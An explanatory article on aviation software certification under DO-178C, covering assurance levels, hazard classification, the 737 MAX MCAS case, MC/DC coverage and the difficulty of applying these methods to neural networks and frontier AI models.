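# DO-178C design assurance levels and the aviation certification of learned systems, as a model for assuring frontier AI

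## How aircraft software is approved

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe, Canada, China and elsewhere accept DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, as a basis for approving the software in civil aircraft. It sorts software into five levels, A to E, by how much harm a fault could do, and lists what a developer must show at each level. Level A is for software whose failure could bring the aircraft down. Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety, and it has no requirements.

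The scheme was developed for programs that engineers write line by line. Since about 2019, regulators and manufacturers have been working on a counterpart for components that learn their behaviour from data. The scheme is also a natural candidate for assuring frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, though how much of it would apply to them depends on how it works in detail.

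### The type certificate and the rule behind it

An airliner cannot enter service until an aviation authority has issued a type certificate, which is the authority's finding that the design meets its airworthiness standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the European Union. The American standards for large aeroplanes are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and EASA's are in CS-25. A manufacturer with an FAA certificate can ask EASA to validate it. Where the two sets of standards differ, the applicant must meet both or obtain an exemption, a special condition or a finding of equivalent safety, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

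Software does not get its own type certificate. The FAA has long approved software only for specific products, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), NASA's reconstruction for the FAA of the reasoning behind DO-178C. Each approval covers a particular program in particular equipment on a particular aircraft.

The rule that matters most for software is section 25.1309, which has the same number in both sets of standards. It covers almost all equipment and systems on the aircraft. The FAA's current guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains that it applies, for example, to the system that warns the pilots of a stall but not to the way an aeroplane naturally stalls.

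The principle behind the rule is that the worse a failure is, the less likely it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the earlier version of that guidance, called this a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between probability and severity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations*, the equivalent section for small aeroplanes, puts almost the same phrase into law. In the European text for large aeroplanes, as the training firm Sassofia (2024) summarises it, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". Engineers assign numerical probabilities to these terms, and how much testing can show about probabilities that small is a separate problem.

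The American criteria dated from 1970, when aircraft systems were much more separate than they are now. The FAA's revised criteria took effect in September 2024. Among other changes, applicants must now limit the likelihood that two failures combine to cause a catastrophe when one of them could go undetected for more than one flight.

### Failure conditions

A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and its occupants when a function is lost or behaves wrongly, whatever the cause. A broken wire and a programming mistake that blank the same display lead to the same failure condition. Failure conditions fall into five classes. The examples below are typical of an airliner, but the class always depends on the particular aircraft and on what else the crew can fall back on.

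- **Catastrophic:** the aircraft can no longer continue safe flight and landing. An example is flight-control computers that drive the control surfaces against the pilots' commands.
- **Hazardous:** safety margins shrink by a large amount, or the crew are so overloaded or distressed that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks properly. A small number of occupants may suffer serious or fatal injuries. One pilot's main display showing a believable but false bank angle, in cloud, could belong here.
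- **Major:** safety margins fall significantly or the crew's workload rises significantly, perhaps with discomfort or injuries to occupants. The crew might lose all their navigation computers in busy airspace and have to find their way with basic radio aids.
- **Minor:** safety margins fall slightly, and the crew can deal with the problem well within their abilities. If the data link to the airline's operations centre drops out, they use the voice radio.
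- **No safety effect:** the seat-back film system crashes.

### Why software gets different treatment

The maker of a hydraulic pump knows from experience roughly how often it wears out, and an engineer can use that figure to calculate how likely the whole system is to fail. If each of two independent pumps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million.

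Software does not wear out. If a program gives the wrong output for some input, the mistake has been there since someone specified or wrote it. (A memory or processor fault can corrupt a program, but that is a hardware failure.) A second copy does not help in the way a second pump does, because two copies given the same input will go wrong together. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, states in its handbook *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such design errors.

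Regulators look at how the developers worked. Development assurance is confidence that developers have found and removed design errors, based on how they specified, built and checked the system. It applies to complex electronics as well as software, since a complicated chip can also contain design errors. A piece of software's design assurance level, also called its software level, determines how rigorous that work must be.

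Holloway and Graydon found that the assurance argument in DO-178C is almost entirely about correctness. Engineers responsible for the whole system define the software's intended function and hand over requirements. The software team breaks these down into more detailed requirements and then into code, and shows that each step is faithful to the one before. A separate safety assessment determines whether the original requirements are safe and sets the assurance level. If that assessment misses a hazard, the software team can follow DO-178C perfectly and still correctly implement a dangerous requirement. This division of labour is sensible in aviation, where the separate assessment reliably exists. Holloway and Graydon warn that adopting DO-178C alone would serve software communities badly if their developers write their own requirements.

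### DO-178C and its companions

Two standards bodies publish the document jointly. RTCA, in the United States, calls it DO-178C, and the European body EUROCAE calls the otherwise identical text ED-12C. It is the fourth version:

- The original DO-178 (1982) laid down a fixed process centred on documentation and testing.
- DO-178A (1985) varied the work with how critical the software was, but still prescribed the process.
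- DO-178B (1992) was a complete rewrite. It replaced the fixed process with objectives, meaning results that the developer must demonstrate, and set them out in tables by level from A to E.
- DO-178C (2011) corrected and clarified the 1992 text. Separate documents appeared alongside it for particular techniques, such as mathematical proof, and for the software tools that developers use.

The committee that wrote the 2011 version had instructions to keep it compatible with its 1992 predecessor where possible, and Holloway and Graydon describe the result as an update rather than a substantial revision. The objectives in use today are therefore largely those of 1992.

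DO-178C covers only the software stage and is used alongside three other documents. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how to choose an assurance level for each part. ARP4761A describes the safety assessment methods used to identify failure conditions. Once the system engineers have divided the work between software and electronics, the software team follows DO-178C and the electronics team follows DO-254.

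The law is 25.1309 and the other airworthiness standards, not any of these documents. DO-178C is one accepted way to show that software complies with the law, and an applicant may propose another. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* states that an applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The activities that DO-178C describes for meeting each objective are suggestions, and a developer can substitute others if the authority agrees. In practice, nearly everyone in civil aviation uses DO-178C to get software approved.

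### The five levels

The counts in this table come from Ansys' *What is DO-178C?*, an introduction by an engineering software company.

| Level | Worst failure condition the software can contribute to | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |

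The biggest step is from Level D to Level C, which is the first level to require scrutiny of the detailed design and source code. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B's, both about checking the finished code, but it requires independence for twelve more objectives than Level B does.

Independence means that someone other than the person who produced an item checks it. The checker can work for the same company and even in the same department. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, another maker of testing tools, notes that a different reporting structure is not necessary. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that the team corrects its mistakes.

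Published counts of the objectives that must be met with independence differ. Rapita Systems' website gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, while Ansys gives 30, 18, 5 and 2. The authoritative source is Annex A of DO-178C, whose tables mark which objectives need independence at each level. The evidence about its contents favours the lower count. According to LDRA, the tables that contain such objectives are those on verification and quality assurance, not the one on liaison with the certification authority.

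Level D is a convenient place to check the counts of objectives that require independence. Verification requires independence only from level B up, so only quality-assurance objectives can count at level D. Holloway and Graydon find two of these, which matches Ansys's figure, while Rapita lists five. Rapita's count is also three too high at every other level, and the same three liaison objectives apply at every level from D to A. Rapita very probably included them by mistake, though it does not break its figures down.

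Rapita's table also lists a failure rate beside each level, which is a target for the failure condition of the whole system. These rates are not derived from the objectives, and meeting all 71 objectives does not establish the software's failure rate.

It is unclear why each objective is assigned to particular levels. The committee tried to write a comprehensive rationale, but Holloway and Graydon report that its members mostly agreed that the objectives were needed but not on why, and agreed least on why they were assigned to particular levels. The table is best read as the settled judgement of experienced engineers.

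### Neural networks, learned components and frontier models

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The last layer gives the answer, for example the position of a runway in the image. The weights start out random and are set by training. A training program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Engineers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but nobody writes down the rule by which the finished network recognises a runway.

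A learned component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training, together with the processing it needs to run, such as the code that crops and rescales a camera image. Aviation standards call it a machine learning constituent. It normally has one narrow job, and ordinary software surrounds it. If the job is to find the runway during an approach, a safety engineer can still ask how a missing or wrong answer would affect the aircraft, and can place that effect in one of the five classes. The step-by-step refinement from requirements to code works less easily, because no requirement corresponds to any individual weight.

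Frontier models are also neural networks, but far larger, and their developers train them on text, computer code and often images and sound from a wide range of sources. Much of this training consists of predicting the next fragment of text, and further training shapes how the model responds to instructions. The trained model can translate a letter, explain a contract or write a program, and with access to other software it can carry out a long series of actions by itself. For certification, the model's size matters less than its lack of a function defined in advance. A learned component on an aircraft has an intended function before it is trained, whereas the user of a frontier model supplies the function in an instruction after training, and the developer may never have considered that use.

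## Assigning a level from the severity of failure

Engineers assign a program's software level before anyone writes the program. They list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and grade the severity of the consequences. That grade determines the function's level. Designers then divide the function among software and hardware components, and each component gets its own level.

### Functional hazard assessment

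The first step is the functional hazard assessment, which the FAA describes as a systematic examination of everything the aircraft and its systems do. These functions include slowing down on the runway and showing the pilots their altitude. For each function, the engineers ask what happens if it stops working and what happens if it works incorrectly. The two failures often differ in severity. If the altimeter goes blank, the pilots know to use another instrument, but if it reads 1,000 feet too high, they could fly into a hillside.

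At the level of the whole aircraft, these failure conditions do not depend on how designers implement a function, so this step stays the same when they use a neural network. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a proposal that covers autonomous aircraft, keeps the traditional assessment and applies it to the learned function like any other. Its illustrative hazard table rates an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic, which means level A. Loss of heading gets the same rating, although the crew of an ordinary airliner would probably have a standby compass.

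The engineers then repeat the exercise for each system, taking its architecture into account. They have to consider combinations of failures, because systems share sensors, power supplies and computers. The FAA warns that individually minor or major failures can be hazardous or catastrophic together. It also acknowledges that a complete list of failures depends on experienced engineering judgement. Applicants are supposed to start the assessment early and revise it as the design develops.

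### Grading the effect

For each failure condition, the engineers consider the effects on the aircraft, the flight crew, the other occupants and sometimes people on the ground. They also consider the phase of flight, since losing an instrument in cruise may matter far less than losing it just before touchdown. Bad weather or a long distance to the nearest airport raises the severity grade, while a second system that does the same job lowers it.

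Crew action can also lower the severity assigned to a failure, if the crew would notice the failure and deal with it. The FAA accepts this argument but does not let crew action replace sound design. The applicant has to verify that the warning will appear in every relevant situation, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists make these judgements, and in complicated cases the applicant confirms them in a simulator.

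The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume the crew acts successfully. It could therefore treat a response that nine in ten crews would manage the same as one that every crew would manage.

Once every failure condition has a grade, the worst one determines the function's level. A function with one catastrophic failure condition and twenty minor ones is level A.

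### Passing levels down to software and hardware

The function's level determines how rigorously engineers develop and check its requirements. The software or electronics that carries out the function has a separate item level, which DO-178C uses. If one item carries out the whole function, the two levels are the same. If a catastrophe would occur only when two independent items both go wrong, a mistake in either one is less dangerous, and the designers can develop one or both at a lower level.

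The committee revising ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, worked out the permitted combinations in the late 2000s. Beland (2008), an engineer at Boeing, presented the draft to an FAA conference in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*. For two independent items the combinations were:

| Failure condition | One item alone | Two items, unequal levels | Two items, equal levels |
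|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the other no lower than C | Both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the other no lower than D | Both at C |
| Major | C | One at C, the other set by its own effect | Both at D |

An item's level may not be lower than the severity of its own failure requires. For example, an item that could be assigned level C because of its partner still needs level B if its failure alone would be hazardous.

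Beland also described a loophole that the committee had to close, which he called "DALgebra". If two Bs make an A, and two Cs make a B, then by that logic four Cs make an A. The draft prevents this by requiring that a function with a catastrophic failure condition, however finely designers divide it, include one member at A or two at B. Designers must also put the pieces together under a level A process. When certification authorities commented on the draft, Beland replied that two Bs "don't easily make a Level A function".

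The 2010 edition of the standard, published by the engineering society SAE, kept the A-and-C combination. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) cites that edition for a typical design in which a simple monitor is at level A and the complicated function it monitors is at level C. The current edition is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide by the software vendor Jama Software, this edition keeps the general principles but moves the detailed procedure for assigning levels to ARP4761A, the companion standard on safety assessment.

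Jama describes the new edition as mainly aligning the two documents, with larger changes left for later. The combinations therefore probably haven't changed, but a designer should confirm them in ARP4761A. The FAA accepts the standard in its circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which refers to the 2010 edition.

### What counts as independent

Independence here has a different meaning from the one in DO-178C, where it means that a second person checks the work. To justify lower levels, the applicant must show that one mistake cannot defeat both items. Beland distinguished two forms:

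- **Functional independence:** the items have different functions and different requirements. A wrong requirement, or a misreading of one, should then affect only one of them.
- **Design independence:** the items have different designs. This protects against a shared coding error, a flaw in a programming language or a fault in a design tool.

An applicant may have independent designs without independent functions, or the reverse. If two teams write different programs from the same specification, the programs have design independence, so their item levels can be lower. The function itself stays at level A because an error in the specification would affect both programs. If two quite different functions rely on the same computer, the computer needs the level that matches the severity of both functions failing together.

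Putting identical boxes at opposite ends of the aircraft helps protect against fire or a burst pipe, but it does not lower the assurance level, because any design mistake in one box is also in the other. After allocating levels to the items, the engineers must check again that no shared part undermines the independence they claimed. Whether separately written programs fail independently is an empirical question, and Beland said that the committee did not intend its rules to endorse writing several versions of a program.

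### A worked example: automatic landing

The example here is an invented airliner that can land itself in fog, and the figures below are also invented. A landing computer steers the aircraft by satellite navigation. A separate check compares its position with a radio beam from the airport and sounds a warning if the two disagree by too much. The pilots must then abandon the landing and climb away, a maneuver called a go-around.

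The hazard assessment for the landing function, before anyone takes the check into account, might include these entries:

| Failure | Situation | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering stops, with a warning | 1,000 feet, clear weather | The pilots land by hand | Minor |
| Steering stops, with a warning | 100 feet, fog | The pilots go around from a low height | Major |
| Steering is wrong, with no warning | 1,000 feet, clear weather | The pilots see the error and take over | Minor |
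| Steering is wrong, with no warning | 100 feet, fog | The aircraft hits the ground beside the runway | Catastrophic |

The last row makes automatic landing a level A function. The applicant cannot use the rarity of fog to argue for a lower level. The draft Beland presented had an allowance for rare outside events, but only for systems that protect against threats such as fire or wind shear. The allowance did not cover operations that the crew plans, and Beland gave automatic landing as an example.

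With the check in place, the catastrophe happens only if the landing computer steers badly and the check misses it. If the computer and the check are independent, the designers can develop both at level B, or put the check at A and the computer as low as C. The second option is attractive because the check is much simpler, but it is allowed only if bad steering is no worse than major when the check works.

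The severity of a landing computer failure depends on how quickly the pilots react. Suppose the warning sounds at 100 feet, the aircraft is descending at 12 feet per second, and it sinks another 40 feet after the pilots begin the go-around. The designers assume the pilots take two seconds to react. The aircraft descends 24 feet in that time and 40 feet during the manoeuvre, so its lowest point is 36 feet above the ground. The crew's workload rises for a few seconds, but the aircraft climbs away, so the designers class the failure as major and assign level C to the landing computer.

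Then they test the assumption with airline crews in a simulator. The faulty satellite receiver that gives the landing computer bad data also blanks the map and sets off a false terrain warning. Faced with three alerts at once, the crews take six seconds to begin the go-around. By then the aircraft has descended 72 feet and needs another 40. It had only 100 feet to begin with, so it hits the ground even though the check worked perfectly.

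Bad steering by the landing computer is now catastrophic without any second failure, so its software has to move from level C to level A. The designers also have to change the system itself, because the failed receiver can now cause a catastrophe by itself, which the airworthiness rules prohibit.

They could let the check start the go-around automatically. If it does so within half a second, the aircraft descends only 6 feet before the manoeuvre begins, and its lowest point is 54 feet. The landing computer can then return to level C, even though its code has not changed at any stage. With these figures, a crew would have to react in less than five seconds to save the aircraft.

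The check must still be independent. If it took the runway's position from the same database as the landing computer, one wrong entry could make both wrong. The lower level for the landing computer would then be unjustified.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than the previous model's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could counter it with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

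The American accident investigation agency, the NTSB, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if the system moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the controls becoming heavy, and that they could hold the aircraft level and trim it back. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which included switching off the electric trim.

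Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. In its flight-test guide, the FAA told applicants to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating a cause such as a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings a faulty sensor would have triggered, including disagreements between airspeed displays and between altitude displays, and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft discusses a ten-second MCAS test by Boeing's test pilot under the heading "catastrophic".

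In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to work at low speeds too. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the maximum movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the classification at major. The larger movement left pilots less time to respond, and Boeing was still relying on them to respond quickly, though the NTSB does not single out this change as the reason the classification was wrong.

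Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each movement but did not fully correct the last few. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The recorded data suggest that its crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back. The switches appear to have been on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

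A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely after eventually switching off the electric trim. So a crew could respond as Boeing expected, but Boeing's classification depended on crews doing so promptly amid several other warnings. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

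### What the investigators found

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to correct this on the MAX, and require manufacturers to review other airliners for which they had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

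The FAA also commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an outside review whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA, as Reuters reported. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked, and was not involved enough, to assess Boeing's proposals properly.

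The panel recommended relying less on pilots in emergencies and building more protection into aircraft systems, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. Some of its findings may be minority views, since they did not need every member's agreement, according to Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

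The FAA's 2024 guidance reflects some of these criticisms. Following an instruction from Congress, it puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Applicants must now consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and how several simultaneous failures might affect the crew. Specialists still have to decide whether the crew's expected response is good enough, without a probability to guide them.

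### How a wrong classification spreads

After Boeing classed the hazard as major, it had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Under the FAA's current figures, a major failure condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so the classification also allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. The FAA's summary of its review of the aircraft lists the single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by repeated MCAS commands and the amount of stabiliser movement. Pilot procedures and training are also designed around the severity of a hazard.

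A major classification calls for software at level C. Level A would have required closer scrutiny of the MCAS code, but would probably not have prevented the accidents. On both flights MCAS reacted as specified to a false sensor reading, and a flawless level A program written to the same requirements would also have pushed the nose down. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

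## The evidence each level demands, and where a neural network falls short

A program's developer has to produce the evidence that DO-178C lists for the program's level. Verification accounts for 43 of the 71 objectives at level A, according to Rapita Systems, and writing the code usually takes 5% or less of the overall effort. Much of the remaining work goes into showing that every requirement has working code and that every line of code serves a requirement.

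### One requirement, from specification to test

The invented airliner that lands itself in fog has an independent check that commands a go-around when the landing computer steers badly. The check's software is at level A so that the landing computer can stay at level C. Suppose the system engineers require that an automatic landing not continue near the ground when the aircraft's position is in doubt. The figures below are also invented.

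The software team first writes a high-level requirement describing what the program must do. For example, below 200 feet, the program must command a go-around within half a second if the satellite and radio positions differ by more than 20 metres, or if the radio beam is lost. The requirement needs numbers because a tester cannot pass or fail a program using a word like "promptly".

The team then writes low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from directly. One requires the program to compare the positions 20 times a second and to report a disagreement when three comparisons in a row exceed 20 metres. The designer added the three-in-a-row rule, which is not in the high-level requirement, so that a single noisy reading would not abort a landing. Engineers call such an addition a derived requirement. The team has to record the reason for it and show the requirement to the safety engineers,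 who need to know that it delays the go-around by a tenth of a second.

A programmer turns the final decision into one line of code:

`go_around := (disagree or beam_lost) and below_200;`

Reviewers compare each stage with the one before it, from the system requirement down to the code. Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. If they feed in positions 25 metres apart at 150 feet, the program must command a go-around within half a second, but it must not do so if the positions are 15 metres apart. They also try abnormal inputs, such as an altimeter that reports a negative height.

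Traceability is the set of documented links between all these items, which the team must be able to follow in both directions. They should be able to trace each requirement down to the code and tests that satisfy it, which shows that nobody forgot it, and each line of code up to the requirement it serves. Suppose a programmer left in a line that disables the go-around command whenever a technician's laptop is connected. No requirement mentions a laptop, so the upward trace fails and somebody has to explain the line or delete it.

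### What each level adds

| Level | Main evidence added to the level below |
|---|---|
| D | Tests of every high-level requirement |
| C | Written standards for requirements, design and code; reviews of the detailed design and the code; tests of every low-level requirement; statement coverage; tests of the data and control signals that pass between parts of the program |
| B | Decision coverage; checks that the design suits the computer it will run on; independence for thirteen more objectives |
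| A | Modified condition/decision coverage; a check of any machine code that the compiler added; independence for twelve more objectives |

DO-178C doesn't state the argument linking this evidence to safety, but the evidence clearly has to cover more of the program's internal detail at higher levels. At level D, the team can treat the program largely as a whole, without examining its internal workings. At level A, it must account even for instructions that no human wrote, such as the extra loops or checks that a compiler sometimes inserts when it translates source code into machine code.

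LDRA explains that independent checking, by someone other than the author, is meant to keep a single misreading from affecting both the program and its verification. If the programmer misread "below 200 feet" as height above sea level and also wrote the test, the program would pass and then fail at any airport in the mountains. Where independence is required, someone other than the programmer must therefore write the tests of low-level requirements. The programmer may still write tests of high-level requirements, because several people usually work on those together.

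### How much of the code the tests reached

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide written for the previous edition of the standard, explains the three measures that DO-178C still uses.

**Statement coverage**, required from level C up, means that the tests ran every statement at least once. One test is enough to cover the go-around line. The measure is weak because that test might still pass if the programmer typed "and" where the requirement needs "or".

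**Decision coverage**, required at levels A and B, means that every decision came out both true and false at least once during testing. Two tests are enough here. In one, the positions disagree, the beam is lost and the aircraft is below 200 feet. In the other, none of these is true. A program that checked only whether the positions disagree would pass both tests.

**Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)**, required only at level A, also demands evidence that each condition matters. For each one, the basic method is to find two tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. If A is the disagreement, B the lost beam and C the height below 200 feet, the line computes (A or B) and C. Three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests suffice:

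| Test | A: positions disagree | B: beam lost | C: below 200 feet | Go-around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | True | No |
| 3 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Only A and the outcome change between tests 1 and 2, so A affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 show it for C. A program that ignored the lost beam would fail test 3, and one that ignored the height would fail test 4.

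In general, MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, while the number of possible combinations doubles with each added condition. An expression with 36 conditions could need as few as 37 tests for MC/DC, but testing all of its roughly 69 billion combinations would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

Such expressions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count from five pieces of level A equipment in 1995. About 81% of roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage does. Two expressions had between 36 and 76 conditions. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

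Full MC/DC does not prove the line is correct. None of the four tests makes A and B true together. If the programmer had written "exactly one of A and B" instead of "A or B", the program would pass all four tests but fail to command a go-around when the positions disagreed and the beam was lost at the same time. A tester working from the requirement would probably include that case, but MC/DC does not require it.

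The result also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. If the programmer splits one line into two, with the first computing A or B and the second combining the result with C, three tests can achieve MC/DC for each line separately. The same three tests would not achieve it for the original line, although both versions do the same thing.

### What untested code reveals

When the tests miss part of the code, the team may not simply write a test that runs it. They have to find out why no requirement led there. Hayhurst and colleagues give four possible causes:

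- **The tests are incomplete.** A requirement covers this code, but nobody tested it properly.
- **The requirements are incomplete.** The code does something necessary that nobody wrote down. The team adds the requirement and then a test for it.
- **The code is dead.** It serves no purpose, like the line about the technician's laptop, and the team removes it.
- **The code is deactivated.** It belongs to another version of the aircraft, and the team must show that it cannot run by accident on this one.

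Missing coverage can also expose a mistake that the tests did not catch. In one example from the tutorial, the requirement is A and (exactly one of B and C), but the programmer types B in place of A. The code passes all four existing tests, but coverage analysis shows that they have not fully exercised it. The engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should then find the error.

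However, code coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer forgets to handle the lost beam, tests can still cover 100% of the code that was written. Only a test written from the requirement will expose the omission, so DO-178C requires tests to cover the requirements as well as the code.

### A neural network in the same process

Suppose the airliner also has a network that finds the runway in a camera image. Its development can begin in the usual way, with a high-level requirement that it report the runway's centreline to within 10 metres whenever the runway is visible. Nobody can define "a visible runway" as a rule about the brightness of pixels, so the engineers have to define it partly with example images. They can still test the requirement, and at level D, tests of high-level requirements are most of the evidence DO-178C requires about the software's behaviour.

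The process fails at level C, where developers must write low-level requirements. A neural network's low-level design is its weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.0372. A reviewer could not tell whether that weight should be 0.0371 instead, or whether it helps the network detect runway edges or motorways.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this gap. It reviews the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems, and assesses whether they are compatible with machine learning. SAE published it as AIR6988 and EUROCAE as ER-022. The two bodies set up the committee in 2019, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities.

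The committee later summarised its concerns for the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards assume that people design software in a form other people can understand and audit, and that its source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, data drives the design. People cannot directly understand the resulting model or directly trace its low-level design to functional requirements. The committee concluded that the learned part needs a new standard, while the existing ones still cover the ordinary software and electronics around it.

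An applicant might try to avoid the problem by treating the weights as data. DO-178C already has a category, parameter data items, for files of values that a program reads, such as a table of engine settings. But the team must verify that such a file is correct, and LDRA notes that where independence applies, the person who verifies it cannot be the one who created it. An engineer can check each engine setting against a specification, but the only specification available for a network might be "the weights shall be those in this file", which would complete the trace on paper without giving a reviewer any useful information. EASA's learning assurance instead relies on evidence about the data and the training, while interpretability researchers are trying to explain what parts of a network compute.

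Structural coverage fails differently, because a network achieves it too easily. The code that runs a basic network is short because it repeats the same few lines of arithmetic for every unit in every layer. One ordinary image is likely to run all of these lines and to produce both negative results, which the code replaces with zero, and positive ones, which it keeps. Each decision has only one condition, so that image could achieve full MC/DC, the coverage measure reserved for software that could cause a crash, yet show almost nothing about whether the network can find runways.

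### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage. The survey counts a neuron as covered if its value is positive, while *DeepXplore* used a threshold of 0.75 in its main comparison. Statement coverage needs no threshold because a statement either runs or does not, but neuron coverage depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses.

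*DeepXplore* ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each network and measured both the lines of Python code they executed and the neurons they activated. It concluded that neuron coverage was a much better indicator of how thorough the testing was. High neuron coverage is certainly harder to achieve. In three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

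Those figures give an engineer no obvious next step. In ordinary software, an unexecuted line points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. A neuron that stays inactive for 10,000 images might respond to a rare kind of handwriting, or it might do nothing useful. No written requirement says what the neuron should do, and removing it could change the network's answers on untested images.

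Other researchers have made the measure finer. One version records the range of values each neuron takes during training, divides that range into sections and checks whether the tests reach every section. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several of these versions, including an adaptation of MC/DC, by how well they reflect the variety of the tests and detect defects.

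A finer measure is useful for assurance only if higher coverage goes with a better network, and the evidence for that is poor. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage has little connection with robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Yan and colleagues compared two ways of generating test inputs. One searched for inputs that raised coverage, and the other used the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter its output. The coverage method found fewer defects and improved robustness less.

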